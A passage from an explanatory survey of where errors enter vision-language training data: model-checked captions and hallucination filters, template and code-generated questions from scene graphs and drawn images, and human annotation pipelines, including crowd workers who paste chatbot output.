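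The method starts with the student model's own mistakes. The student describes an image, GPT-3.5 extracts the objects and attributes it mentions, and the object detector GroundingDINO looks for them. If the detector finds no cloud, for example, a template produces the question "Is there a cloud in the image?" and the answer that there is none. Other templates produce questions about real objects, attributes and positions.

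| Student | Original model | After LRV-Instruction | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 52.8% | 69.7% | 75.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 58.4% | 65.3% | 67.0% |

The table gives average accuracy across the three POPE settings. This comparison favors the targeted data, which use COCO images and the same form of question as POPE. Hu, Tu and Sang also ran a fairer comparison, using the same LRV-Instruction images and the same number of records for both methods, and MiniGPT-4 still did better with the targeted records. But all the tests use closed questions, so they do not measure whether the model still invents clouds in its descriptions. Some skills that the data did not target also got worse. For example, mPLUG-Owl's accuracy on a set of counting questions fell from 44.7% to 33.3%.

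### How well current models detect false sentences

The checkers in *HalluciDoctor* date from 2023. *AlignBench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025) tested much stronger ones on about 89,000 sentences that people had labelled as correct or incorrect. Six captioning models wrote most of the sentences, and the rest were prompts paired with generated pictures.

Each checker saw the image and one sentence and rated the sentence's correctness from 0 to 100. The benchmark measures AUROC, the probability that a checker rates a randomly chosen correct sentence above a randomly chosen incorrect one, on a scale where random ratings score 50 and perfect ratings score 100. GPT-5 had the highest average, 81.2, and the best open model, Llama-4, scored 76.2.

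The *HalluciDoctor* audit used similarity scores from BLIP to judge relations and attributes. BLIP's successor, BLIP-2, scored 51.1 when used to measure image-text similarity, hardly better than chance. The audit's figures for these two kinds of error, before and after cleaning, are therefore less trustworthy than its figures for objects.

In March 2026 the same team published *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark with captions from newer models. Gemini-3-Pro was the best checker on average, at 79.8, followed by GPT-5 at 77.9. The table shows how their scores depend on which model wrote the captions. Share-Captioner is the model that wrote most of the ShareGPT4V dataset.

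| Captioning model | False sentences | Gemini-3-Pro as checker | GPT-5 as checker | Llama-4 (109B) as checker | GPT-4o as checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share-Captioner | 26.6% | 85.2 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama-4 (109B) | 14.8% | 83.0 | 78.4 | 59.9 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 80.7 | 72.3 | 67.8 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 75.8 | 69.8 | 65.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 6.5% | 54.2 | 60.4 | 56.2 | 58.9 |

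Newer captioning models make far fewer errors, but their errors are harder to detect. No checker in the study scored above 62.2 on Gemini-3-Pro's captions. Models released since the study may be better checkers, but their captions may also contain subtler errors.

When errors are rare, even a fairly good checker deletes more true sentences than false ones. Suppose 65 of 1,000 sentences are false, and a checker removes 55% of the false ones and 20% of the true ones, which is realistic for an AUROC in the mid-seventies. It removes 36 false sentences and 187 true ones. This lowers the share of false sentences from 6.5% to 3.7% but discards more than a fifth of the text.

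A stricter filter keeps only the highest-rated sentences. Saito and colleagues had Llama-4 rate GPT-4o's sentences and kept the top 20%. Of these, 5.0% were false, compared with 8.2% before filtering, so discarding four fifths of the sentences lowered the share of false ones by less than half. The same filter worked much better on captions from weaker models.

Checkers have particular trouble with counts and the direction something faces. They also rate sentences from the beginning of a caption higher than later ones, whether or not they are true, even though they see each sentence in isolation. Saito and colleagues suggest this is because opening sentences tend to be general summaries of a kind common in training data.

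Finding the exact false words is even harder. The researchers gave models a sentence known to be false and asked them to mark the error. Llama-4 (400B) did best in this test, but only 24.2% of the passages it marked sufficiently overlapped the ones that people had marked. This is a problem for methods that delete single phrases, such as *HalluciDoctor*, although its separate questions may make the task easier.

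The human labels are also uncertain. In *AlignBench*, annotators gave the same label 77% of the time, but they would have agreed about 68% of the time by chance because most sentences are correct. The researchers settled the conflicting cases themselves.

### Errors that the teacher and the checker share

A filter can remove a false statement only if the checker rates it as false. Using several checkers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three checkers accepts a false statement 20% of the time, and the statement stays in the data if at least two accept it. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that it stays is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. If all three always make the same mistakes, the probability is 20%, the same as with one checker.

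Real checkers fall between these extremes. Saito and colleagues found that averaging the ratings of Llama-4 and GPT-5-mini raised the AUROC on Share-Captioner's sentences to 86.0, 4.5 points above the better model alone. On Gemini-3-Pro's captions, the gain was only 1.7 points, to 57.9.

Models are especially bad at finding their own errors. Gemini-3-Pro was the best checker overall but scored only 54.2 on its own captions, below GPT-5 and even GPT-4o. Llama-4 (109B) scored 59.9 on its own captions and 67.8 on GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o's errors are usually harder to detect. A developer who uses one model as both teacher and checker will miss many of the model's mistakes.

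Different models can also share a bias because they have learned from similar text. When Saito and colleagues paired sentences with random images, Llama-4 assigned higher probability to the false sentences than to the true ones, which suggests that many false statements are what one would expect to read in a caption. If a teacher adds a car to its description of an empty road because roads usually have cars, a checker with the same bias is more likely to accept it.

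Such errors may do the most harm if left in, because student models learn consistent mistakes more easily than scattered ones, as in the kitchen example. Filtering may remove the scattered errors and leave the consistent ones, in which case it would reduce the harm by less than it reduces the overall error rate. None of these studies tests this directly.

*HalluciDoctor*'s large improvement may not carry over to data written by a strong model that can see the images. GPT-4 wrote the LLaVA data without seeing them, so any checker that could see them had information that GPT-4 lacked. A checker has no such advantage when the model that wrote the data could see the images too.

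### Preference training as a later repair

Developers can also correct a student after it has learned from faulty data. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the target text but does not single out false text to make less likely. Preference training uses two responses to the same image, one more accurate than the other. A common method, direct preference optimisation, has the loss

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) ÷ p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) ÷ p₀(worse))]),

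where p is the student's probability for a response, p₀ is its probability before this training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better response becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) applied this to LLaVA-1.5, whose training data include the LLaVA records. LLaVA-1.5 first captions an image several times, and an image generator makes a new picture from each caption. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, lists the objects that the new pictures share with the original. LLaVA-1.5 then uses this list as a guide to write more descriptions, and the larger model picks a better and a worse one for training.

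The 7-billion-parameter version hallucinated in 4.0% of its responses on the benchmark Object HalBench, down from 51.3%. Scores on three general tests of visual understanding rose by 2 to 7 points. Other preference methods had side effects. RLAIF-V, for example, reduced hallucinated responses to 8.6% but lowered the model's score on CV-Bench, one of those general tests, from 61.9 to 42.4.

These results show that much of the hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 is reversible, whether it came from false training text or another cause. But the main comparison does not include how many real objects the models mention, so some of the improvement could come from mentioning fewer objects overall. The method also uses another model to judge which description is better, so errors that this model shares with the student can remain here too.

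## Producing training text with rules and programs

A program can write training text by filling fixed sentence templates from labels that describe an image. It adds nothing beyond the labels, so it cannot invent plausible details as a language model does. But wrong labels produce wrong text, because the program doesn't check them against the image. Some developers avoid this problem by having the program draw the image too, so that its content is known from the start.

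### From a scene graph to questions and answers

A scene graph lists the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. A small one for the park photograph described earlier could contain six objects (woman, book, bench, dog, bicycle, tree), two attributes (the dog is brown, the bicycle is red) and four relations (woman on bench, woman reading book, dog under bench, bicycle leaning against tree).

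Each type of question needs only a simple rule. The last column of the table shows the result if someone labels the dog as a cat.

| Type | Rule | Pair from the correct graph | Pair if the dog's label is "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Choose an object name and count the objects that have it | How many dogs are there? 1 | How many cats are there? 1 |
| Attribute | Choose an object and look up its colour | What colour is the dog? Brown | What colour is the cat? Brown |
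| Relation | Choose a relation and look up its first object | What is under the bench? A dog | What is under the bench? A cat |

One wrong label causes errors in all three pairs, and every further template that uses the label adds one more. Rerunning the program repeats these errors, whereas a language model might leave out an invented detail on its next attempt. But anyone who finds the mistake can fix every pair by correcting the label and rerunning the program.

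Programs can also chain rules together. Hudson and Manning (2019) generated the 22 million questions in *GQA* this way, using Visual Genome scene graphs for 113,000 images. To answer "What color is the apple on the white table?", their program selects the tables, keeps the white one, follows the relation "on" to the apple and returns the apple's colour. The answer depends on five labels: two object names, two colours and a relation. If each label had an independent 95% chance of being correct, all five would be correct about 77% of the time.

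### Wrong and missing labels

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, measured how often label errors lead to wrong answers in template questions. They rechecked the 500 COCO images in POPE, a test that generates yes/no questions from a template and COCO's human labels. Of the questions with the stored answer "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had, for example, labelled parsley as broccoli and a scooter as a motorcycle. Of the questions with the stored answer "no", 1.7% had the wrong answer, mostly because the annotators had overlooked something small or partly hidden. Another 4.3% were ambiguous because they depended on how an object is defined, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. A program that wrote training questions from the same labels would copy the same errors.

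The wrong "no" answers were more common for plausible objects. They made up 0.3% of the answers about randomly chosen objects labeled absent, but 2.2% in the adversarial setting, which asks about objects that often appear with those in the picture. Plausible objects labeled absent make the most useful training questions, but they are also the most likely to be in the picture despite the label.

COCO's annotators checked every image for all 80 object types. Scene graphs have no such fixed list, so they leave more out. *AGQA* (2021), a benchmark of template questions about videos, traces the resulting errors to the assumptions that anything without a label is absent and that a question with several answers has only one. If the park photograph also showed an unlabelled bag under the bench, a program could answer "no" to "Is there a bag?" and name the dog as the only thing under the bench.

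Relations are especially incomplete. *Not All Relations are Equal* (2021) points out that standard scene graph datasets, including Visual Genome, assume a single relation label for each pair of objects. But a dog can be both under a bench and behind it. Hudson and Manning reduced the problem by avoiding questions that tend to have several answers, such as what is on a table. They also removed unlikely relations from the graphs before writing questions. Some gaps are still hard to repair by program. *DeiSAM* (2024) describes an example built from a Visual Genome graph that omits two correct objects and includes a wrong one, and concludes that such cases need another way of identifying the objects.

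### ProVision

*ProVision* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of scene graphs as a source of training text. It used 24 programs to produce questions about single images and 14 to produce questions comparing several images. The questions cover object counts, attributes, relations, positions and which of two things is closer to the camera. A question about several images might be which one contains the most red objects. The programs produced more than 10 million examples, each with a short answer and a multiple-choice version.

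Visual Genome's human annotators made some of the scene graphs. Zhang and colleagues automatically built graphs for another 120,000 web images. One model finds and names the objects, a second traces their outlines, a third lists their attributes, a fourth describes the relation between each pair, and a fifth estimates depth.

They then trained xGen-MM-4B, a vision-language model, with and without these examples. The examples made up about 5% of the data in each training stage that included them. The table shows the average score on 11 benchmarks.

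| Stage with ProVision data | Human-made graphs | Automatic graphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | 59.5 | 58.9 |
| Pre-training only | 59.7 | 59.6 |
| Both | 60.1 | 59.7 |

The gains were uneven across the 11 benchmarks. With human-made graphs in both stages, the score on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench, a test of basic visual skills, rose from 62.9 to 70.2, which was about two fifths of the total gain. Scores on several others, including SEED and TextVQA, hardly changed.

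In these runs the ProVision examples were added to the usual data, so the model also trained for longer. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with LLaVA-1.5-7B avoids that problem because it kept the total the same, replacing between 5% and 50% of the instruction data with examples from human-made graphs. The model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 56.6 to between 56.9 and 58.7, depending on the share replaced and the answer format. The headline gains on CV-Bench, 7 points on the two-dimensional part and 8 on the three-dimensional part, are the best results from many such combinations.

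The examples that compare images also helped, but only in moderate amounts. They raised the score of another model, Mantis-SigLIP-8B, on a multi-image test from 54.4 to as much as 62.7. When they replaced half of that model's instruction data, its average across eight benchmarks fell slightly below the original 59.1.

### Human-made and automatic graphs

Human-made graphs did better in every row of the table, but by 0.6 points at most, and the two sets of graphs describe different images. The gap also depended on quantity. When Zhang and colleagues added examples from automatic graphs to LLaVA-1.5's data, equal to 5% of its size, the average was 56.4, slightly worse than with none. With ten times as many, it was 59.0, the same as the best result with human-made graphs.

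These benchmark scores do not measure how many of the answers were false. The closest evidence is a manual check of the attribute model on 200 samples, which found that 91.9% of the attributes it listed were correct. Zhang and colleagues report no such check for relations, which were the weakest part of earlier automatic graphs. *Understanding the Role of Scene Graphs in Visual Question Answering* (2021) found that automatic graphs missed about 3 of the 16 objects in a typical human-made graph, added many false attributes, and shared only one or two relations with it. A question-answering system that used the automatic graphs did no worse without the relations. Detectors have since improved, but to get a relation right, the pipeline must still identify two objects correctly and then judge how they are arranged.

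Generating scene graphs automatically also reintroduces large models. ProVision's attribute model is a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, and in *Synthetic Visual Genome* (2025) GPT-4 edits graphs that a smaller model produced. If such a graph contains a hallucination, the templates copy it into the training text, as they would any other wrong label.

### Rules based on bounding boxes

A program can avoid uncertain relation labels by working out positions from bounding boxes. Elmaaroufi, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *GRAID*, did this for photographs of road scenes and produced over 8.5 million question-answer pairs. In their rule, object A is to the right of object B if the boxes do not overlap and

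left edge of A > right edge of B.

Suppose a truck's box extends from 10% to 40% of the image's width. A traffic sign between 55% and 60% is to its right, since 55 is greater than 40. But for a sign between 35% and 45%, the program answers no, although many people would say the sign is to the right of the truck. The disagreement comes from the rule, since the labels are correct.

Four people checked 317 of the pairs and found a problem with 28, or 9%. Only five of the problems were mistakes in the original labels. Most of the others were questions or answers the checkers found unclear.

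The boxes in this dataset came from human annotators. Rules do much worse when the measurements are unreliable. The same study examined 250 pairs from a dataset whose answers rely on distances estimated from single photographs, and found 57.6% of the answers wrong. One answer gives the distance between a clock tower and a bus as 61 centimetres. (The paper's abstract gives 57.6% as the share of valid pairs, but the detailed counts contradict this.)

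After training on GRAID's road scenes, Llama 3.2 11B improved on several other benchmarks, but some of these gains are hard to interpret. On questions in the BLINK benchmark about which of two points is closer, its accuracy rose from 10.5% to 51.6%, about what random guessing would achieve. The original model probably failed to answer in the expected form, so the training may have taught it the format rather than how to judge depth. The improvement from 36.4% to 67.1% on BLINK's questions about spatial relations is more convincing because the final score is well above chance.

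### Drawing the image from known content

If a program draws an image, no one has to label it. For PixMo-Clocks, the 826,000 clock images described earlier, Deitke and colleagues combined about 50 watch bodies with about 160,000 faces and set each watch to a random time. An image's label can be wrong only if the program has a bug, such as one that draws the hour hand in the wrong place.

The skill transferred well to real clocks. On photographs and film stills, Molmo-7B-D read the time correctly in 68.2% of cases, compared with 2.7% for GPT-4o and 9.1% for the best of the other general models tested, all from 2023 or 2024. A specialised clock-reading model scored 78.9%. The drawn clocks have plain backgrounds, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

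Charts and documents need more varied content than clocks, so developers use language models to write the drawing code. For PixMo-Docs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote code for 255,000 charts, tables, diagrams and other documents. GPT-4o mini then wrote 2.3 million question-answer pairs from the code, without seeing the images. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Text-Rich Image Understanding via Code-Guided Synthetic Multimodal Data Generation*, describe a larger successor, CoSyn, with 400,000 images, and write the process as

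p(image, text | topic) = p(code | topic) × p(image | code) × p(text | code).

Generating training text from an image's code works better than generating it from a caption. The language model works only from text in both cases, but the code specifies everything in the image, whereas a caption leaves most of it out. The model can invent a sales figure without making the training text wrong, because the chart shows the same figure.

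As the formula shows, errors can still enter because the text depends on the code and not on the finished image. The language model can misread the code or make an arithmetic mistake. The code may include a label that is hidden behind another element, so a question about the label cannot be answered from the image. The code may also give a bar's value as 47.3 when the chart prints no number. The answer "47.3" is accurate, but a student that can see only that the bar is a little below 50 has to guess, as with the kitchen clocks it could not detect.

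Removing PixMo-Docs from Molmo's training data lowered the average on 11 benchmarks from 76.9 to 75.8. Removing PixMo-Clocks did not change that average, although Molmo read clocks far better than other models. A general average can therefore fail to reflect the value of data for a narrow skill.

Later systems use vision-language models to supply the code. In *ChartNet* (2026), a vision-language model turns an existing chart into code, and a language model then varies the code to produce over a million new charts of 24 types. In *Chart-CoCa* (2025), a vision-language model uses code to create chart training data for itself. If a model misreads the original chart, the training answer can still be correct, because the program draws a new chart that matches the code.

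### Narrow topics, stiff wording and short answers

A program can generate questions only about what its labels or drawing code contain. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) compared Visual Genome's scene graphs with questions people had written about the same images, and found only 40% of the answers in the graphs. Many of the missing answers to "where" questions were names of whole scenes, such as "bedroom" or "zoo", which the graphs rarely include.

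Templates also produce odd sentences, such as the ProVision question "Tell me what is the number of stop sign that you see?" Results on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, suggest that training on formulaic questions can leave a model less able to answer natural ones. About 74% of ChartQA's training questions come from an older language model whose output follows a limited set of patterns, and the rest come from people. PaliGemma, a model trained on this data, answered 88.5% of the machine-written test questions correctly but only 54.2% of the human-written ones. The human questions may be harder, but the more varied CoSyn data narrowed the gap in Yang and colleagues' own model, raising its accuracy from 70.4% to 79.1% on human questions and from 92.2% to 93.4% on machine-written ones.

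Rule-based answers are usually a word or a number, and too many of them can make a model worse at other tasks. When ProVision's short answers made up half of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, the average score was 56.9, compared with 58.6 for an equal mix of short and multiple-choice answers. Deitke and colleagues marked most of their short-answer datasets with a tag in the prompt, so that Molmo would learn to answer briefly only when the tag was present. CoSyn adds a written explanation to each short answer, which improved results on multi-step questions.

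Adding more templates does not always solve a difficult task. *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on template questions about flowcharts, and the model's accuracy on new flowcharts rose from 41.0% to 76.1%. Counting remained hard, especially when a flowchart had many similar boxes close together.

### Measured effects on hallucination

The main results for ProVision, GRAID and CoSyn show that rule-based data can improve visual skills, but they do not include CHAIR or POPE, so they do not show whether it reduces hallucination. There are reasons to expect that it could. In *Perceiving Beyond Language Priors* (2025), for example, a program places randomly chosen objects on a grid and asks what they are and how they are arranged. A student model cannot answer by relying on which objects usually occur together, a habit that contributes to many hallucinations. But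 the method also makes two other changes to training, so its results cannot show how much the grids helped.

Two experiments described earlier give more direct evidence. Training MiniGPT-4 on Hu, Tu and Sang's template questions about objects it had hallucinated made it more accurate on POPE. Qi and Wang's template questions made Qwen3-VL-8B less accurate when the labels were unchecked and more accurate when the answers were verified, so whether this kind of template helped or did harm depended on the accuracy of the labels. Both experiments tested yes-or-no questions, so they don't show how rule-based data affects the long descriptions in which models hallucinate most.

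## How human annotation is collected and where it goes wrong

Templates can only cover what their labels contain, so developers still rely on people for long descriptions and unusual questions. But describing a picture in several paragraphs is tiring, and annotators who have to type may leave things out or paste in a chatbot's answer. Some research teams therefore let annotators speak their descriptions, while others divide the writing into smaller steps or give annotators a model's draft to correct.

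### Describing images aloud

Onoe, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *DOCCI*, report that even expert annotators tired of writing detailed descriptions from scratch.

To collect PixMo-Cap, the captions on which they pre-trained Molmo, Deitke and colleagues asked annotators to describe images aloud instead. The images came from the web and covered about 70 topics, including street signs, memes, drawings and blurry photographs. As they talked, annotators answered seven questions: what the image shows at first glance, which objects it contains and how many, what any text says, where the objects are, what subtle details are noticeable, what is in the background, and what the style and colours are.

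At first, three annotators described each image for at least 60 seconds. Later the team used one annotator per image for at least 90 seconds, which was more efficient and, they report, just as good. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so 90 seconds is enough for about 225 words.

Software transcribed the recordings, and a text-only language model then summarised the transcripts for each image into one caption. If an image had only one transcript, the model removed spoken mannerisms and evened out the style. The collection covers 712,000 images, and its captions are about five times as long as those in Localized Narratives, an earlier collection that also used speech.

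The clean-up step can introduce errors because the language model isn't given the image. If one annotator says there are two dogs and another says three, the model has to choose one number or leave it out. It also can't detect a transcription error unless the resulting text makes no sense.

Deitke and colleagues call each recording an "audio receipt" and treat it as proof that no vision-language model wrote the description. It is good evidence, but an annotator could still read a chatbot's caption aloud. The minimum recording time makes this less tempting, since the annotator has to speak for at least 90 seconds either way.

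*DenseAnnotate* (Lin, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2025) combined speech with pointing. Annotators marked and named at least five objects in each image, so someone else can check each name against the marked location. The dataset covers 3,531 images, along with 3D scenes and objects, and has descriptions in 20 languages.

Annotators could edit their transcripts to correct typing errors, which also let them paste in other text. The platform kept both the original and edited transcripts so that a large difference would reveal text nobody had spoken. GPT-4o then merged the transcripts, a step that could turn a speaker's guess into a statement of fact. In one sample, for example, the speaker mentions "what appears to be kimchi", which a model might shorten to "kimchi".

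### Dividing the writing into steps

Other teams still had annotators type, but made each writing task smaller. To build the Densely Captioned Images dataset (DCI), Urbanek, Bordes and colleagues (*A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens*, 2024) used software to outline the regions of each image. Annotators wrote a short caption, described the regions one at a time, and then wrote an overall description of how the regions relate. They could skip regions that were uninteresting or badly outlined.

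Software outlined regions of each image and annotators described them one by one, producing an average of 1,111 words for each of 7,805 images. Working region by region makes it harder to overlook a whole part of the picture, although the software did not outline everything. In an earlier version, annotators also had to choose the regions themselves, which took much longer and often gave worse text. The team received over 800 submissions in the first qualifying round and eventually admitted 120 people to the full task.

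Onoe and colleagues divided the work for DOCCI by level of detail. Annotators first wrote short notes on the main objects and their attributes, then combined the notes into a draft, and finally added colours, textures and relations. To keep the text purely human, the team did not correct the mistakes that a spelling and grammar checker found.

One of the researchers and his family took DOCCI's photographs, and they deliberately included groups of very similar ones, such as the same cats in different poses. A description therefore has to mention what sets its picture apart. When people read a description and chose between five similar pictures, they picked the right one 97.1% of the time. This shows that the descriptions contain enough detail to tell similar pictures apart, but not that every statement is true, since a reader can often recognise a picture despite one wrong detail.

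For the video dataset PLM-STC, Cho and colleagues divided the annotation among three groups of people. The first group chose a moving person, animal or object and outlined it with the help of software. The second described what that subject did in each period of the video and was told to include only what was directly visible. The third checked that every word described something in the video, removed repetition and added any major actions that were missing. Unlike a general request for high-quality text, the word-by-word check directly targets hallucinations. The process produced 194,200 captions.

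### Correcting a model's draft

In *ImageInWords* (Garg, Burns and colleagues, 2024), PaLI-3, a vision-language model with 5 billion parameters, first described each object separately, and annotators corrected the descriptions. An annotator then combined these with a model-written caption of the whole image, and up to two more annotators revised the result in turn. The team retrained the model after every 1,000 or so images, so that its drafts improved.

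After three rounds, the descriptions were 20% longer than three separate descriptions of the same image would have been on average, and they took 30% less time. The later annotators did not know which parts a model had written, so they had no reason to favour those parts. But their instructions were to focus on adding material and to remove only obvious errors, which makes plausible errors more likely to remain.

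Garg and colleagues reduced the number of rounds once successive versions were about 80% similar in wording. They treat this similarity as a sign of quality, but it could also mean that annotators had begun to accept the existing text without checking it closely.

PixMo-AskModelAnything, a set of 162,000 question-answer pairs for Molmo, relies more on models. An annotator chooses an image and writes a question. One program reads any text in the image, and a vision-language model trained on PixMo-Cap writes a caption. A text-only language model then answers the question using the extracted text and the caption. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the annotator explains what is wrong and asks for another, repeating this until they accept one.

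A vision-language model supplied most of the answering model's information about the image, and the annotator was the only safeguard against its mistakes. Deitke and colleagues say they collected this data without external vision-language models, which is accurate because they had trained this captioning model themselves.

In PLM-FGQA, which has 2.4 million question-answer pairs about short video clips, models wrote the questions. Cho and colleagues obtained the answers in two ways:

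- For 17.8% of the training pairs, a model wrote the answer and a person accepted it. The model had help from video titles, speech transcripts and object detectors.
- For the other 82.2%, a person wrote the answer from scratch. These annotators also had information such as the name of the task in the video, and they could consult sites such as WikiHow.

Annotators discarded questions they couldn't answer from the clip, including those with false premises. The team or its contractors audited 13% of the training set. Extra information could help annotators name an unfamiliar tool, but could also lead them to report what usually happens in a task when the clip doesn't clearly show what happened.

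*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) extended the spoken method to 104,000 videos. Annotators described short clips aloud and then summarised the whole video. Software transcribed the speech and a text-only language model rewrote it, as for PixMo-Cap. The original Molmo then captioned individual frames, and a language model merged these captions with the human descriptions. The merged captions average 924 words. If Molmo mentioned a cup that wasn't in a frame, the merging model could copy it into a caption that otherwise came from people.

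For the questions about videos, annotators wrote the question and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the answer from a caption by an early version of Molmo2. Annotators then accepted the draft or improved it in a dialogue with Claude. Clark and colleagues label both datasets "human" and say they used no closed vision-language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a closed model that can read images, so the claim about closed models is true only in the sense that Claude worked from text instead of the video.

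### What "human-annotated" includes

The table shows how much of the text in these collections can come from a model.

| Collection | What people contribute | What a model can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| DOCCI | The whole description | Nothing, by design |
| PixMo-Cap | A spoken description | The final wording |
| Molmo2 captions | A spoken description | The final wording and details of individual frames |
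| ImageInWords | Corrections and additions | Anything in the draft that annotators leave unchanged |
| PLM-FGQA | Answers, or approval of answers | All the questions and 17.8% of the training answers |
| PixMo-AskModelAnything | Questions, and approval of answers | The full text of the answers |

If "human-annotated" means that the content comes from people looking at the image, DOCCI and PixMo-Cap clearly qualify. The Molmo2 captions qualify only in part, and the answers in PixMo-AskModelAnything are better described as model-generated text that a person approved.

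In practice, "human-annotated" usually means that a person looked at the image at some point and could influence the text. A model may still have written the questions, the first draft or the final wording, and the finished text may never have been compared with the image.

### Omissions, disagreements and wrong labels

People overlook things even without a model's help. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled more than 10,000 pieces of text for what they reveal about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a vegetarian. An expert later reviewed cases where the human labels and a language model disagreed. For eight of the nine labels, annotators were right more than 90% of the time when they applied the label, but they often missed about half of the cases where it applied. These figures exaggerate the problem because they cover only the disputed cases. Someone listing the objects in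 a crowded photograph could easily make the same kind of mistake, although these figures are for text.

Human-written descriptions also contain false statements. Garg and colleagues made new descriptions for 112 DCI images and 100 DOCCI images, then asked raters to compare them with the originals for hallucinations. The raters preferred the new description for 47% of the DCI images and the original for 5%. For DOCCI, the figures were 47% and 12%. These figures measure preferences rather than errors, and the team was testing its own method. Still, they suggest that many of the original descriptions contained mistakes that another round of checking could remove.

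The best-measured errors are in COCO's object labels. For RePOPE, the corrected version of POPE, Neuhaus and Hein had two people agree on a new label for every question. Among other mistakes, COCO's annotators had labelled a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. They had also missed people behind glass and a strip of carrot in some coleslaw.

Models often agreed with the wrong labels. The correction changed the answer to about 140 questions from "yes" to "no". In the random setting, InternVL2.5-26B had 60 false positives under the old labels and 111 under the corrected ones. It must therefore have answered "yes" to at least 51 of the changed questions, and those answers were correct under the old labels. The objects may look alike, or the model may have learned the mistakes from COCO's labels.

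The corrections also changed the models' rankings. InternVL2.5-26B had the highest average F1 score of 17 models on POPE but came tenth on RePOPE, while Ovis2-4B rose from third to first.

Wrong labels matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a system that answers some questions after a single look at the image. On POPE, 234 of these quick answers counted as wrong. With RePOPE's labels, 137 were correct and another 41 were answers to ambiguous questions, which left 56 real mistakes.

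Annotators sometimes disagree on questions that have no right answer, such as whether an airport vehicle counts as a car. RePOPE leaves these questions out. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) instead records how likely people are to choose each label. This approach would also suit training data, since a single label makes an uncertain case look certain.

### Annotators who use language models

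Crowdsourced annotators are paid for small online tasks, so they can earn more per hour by having a chatbot do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated how often this happens by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. The researchers trained a classifier on summaries known to come from people or from ChatGPT, then applied it to 46 new ones. It flagged 21 (46%) as ChatGPT-written at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at 98%. Keystroke records showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier, which did not use those records, rated all five as human.

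The sample was small, and summarising a text is an especially easy task to hand to a chatbot. The same group repeated the test with 168 workers on another platform, Prolific, and obtained similar estimates (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*).

Later studies used surveys. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 participants across the two platforms about drones and privacy, and looked for signs such as pasted text. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants with the length of their answers.

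| Source | Data collected | Platform | Estimated use of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | July 2023 | Prolific | 33–35% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | May–July 2025 | Prolific | about 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific | under 10% |
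| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | over 80% |

The rows do not show a trend over time, because the tasks and detection methods differ. But the two results from Xu and Malkin are directly comparable, and they show that the choice of platform can matter a great deal. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports a higher figure for Prolific from another study, in which nearly a third of about 800 users said they had used language models in some of their survey work. That figure is a share of users, not of the answers in one survey.

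None of these studies asked people to describe images. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues made cheating harder by showing the abstract as a picture, so that workers could not copy the text. Chatbots now read images well, so using a picture would not protect a captioning task.

Discouraging workers from using language models can reduce that use, but it can also lower the quality of their work. In a second experiment with 720 Prolific workers, Veselovsky and colleagues directly asked some not to use language models and showed them the text as a picture. Estimated use was 15.9% in this group and 27.6% among workers with no restrictions. But summaries by workers who were directly asked kept less of the essential information, even when the classifier rated the summaries as human-written. Xu and Malkin detected no use on Prolific after asking participants to avoid AI, but found that blocking copy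 and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered answer quality.

Asking workers afterwards whether they used a model is unreliable. Veselovsky and colleagues had strong evidence, such as impossibly fast work, that 31 people had done so, but only 11 of them admitted it. Researchers may also miss model-written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), only 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing any. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed them.

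Detection is even harder for labels, because a "yes" from a person looks the same as a "yes" from a model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how far two workers' answers agree beyond what a language model's answers to the same questions would predict. Workers who both report a dog that the model missed have probably looked at the picture, while those who agree only where the model would have given the same answer may have copied it.

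Pasted captions would bring a model's hallucinations into data that developers believe humans wrote, so developers would have less reason to filter for hallucinations. The text would also be more uniform. In a study by Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries flagged as model-written had a similarity score of 45.6%, compared with 27.1% for the rest. If several annotators use the same chatbot, they may repeat the same mistakes.

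### Errors that survive review

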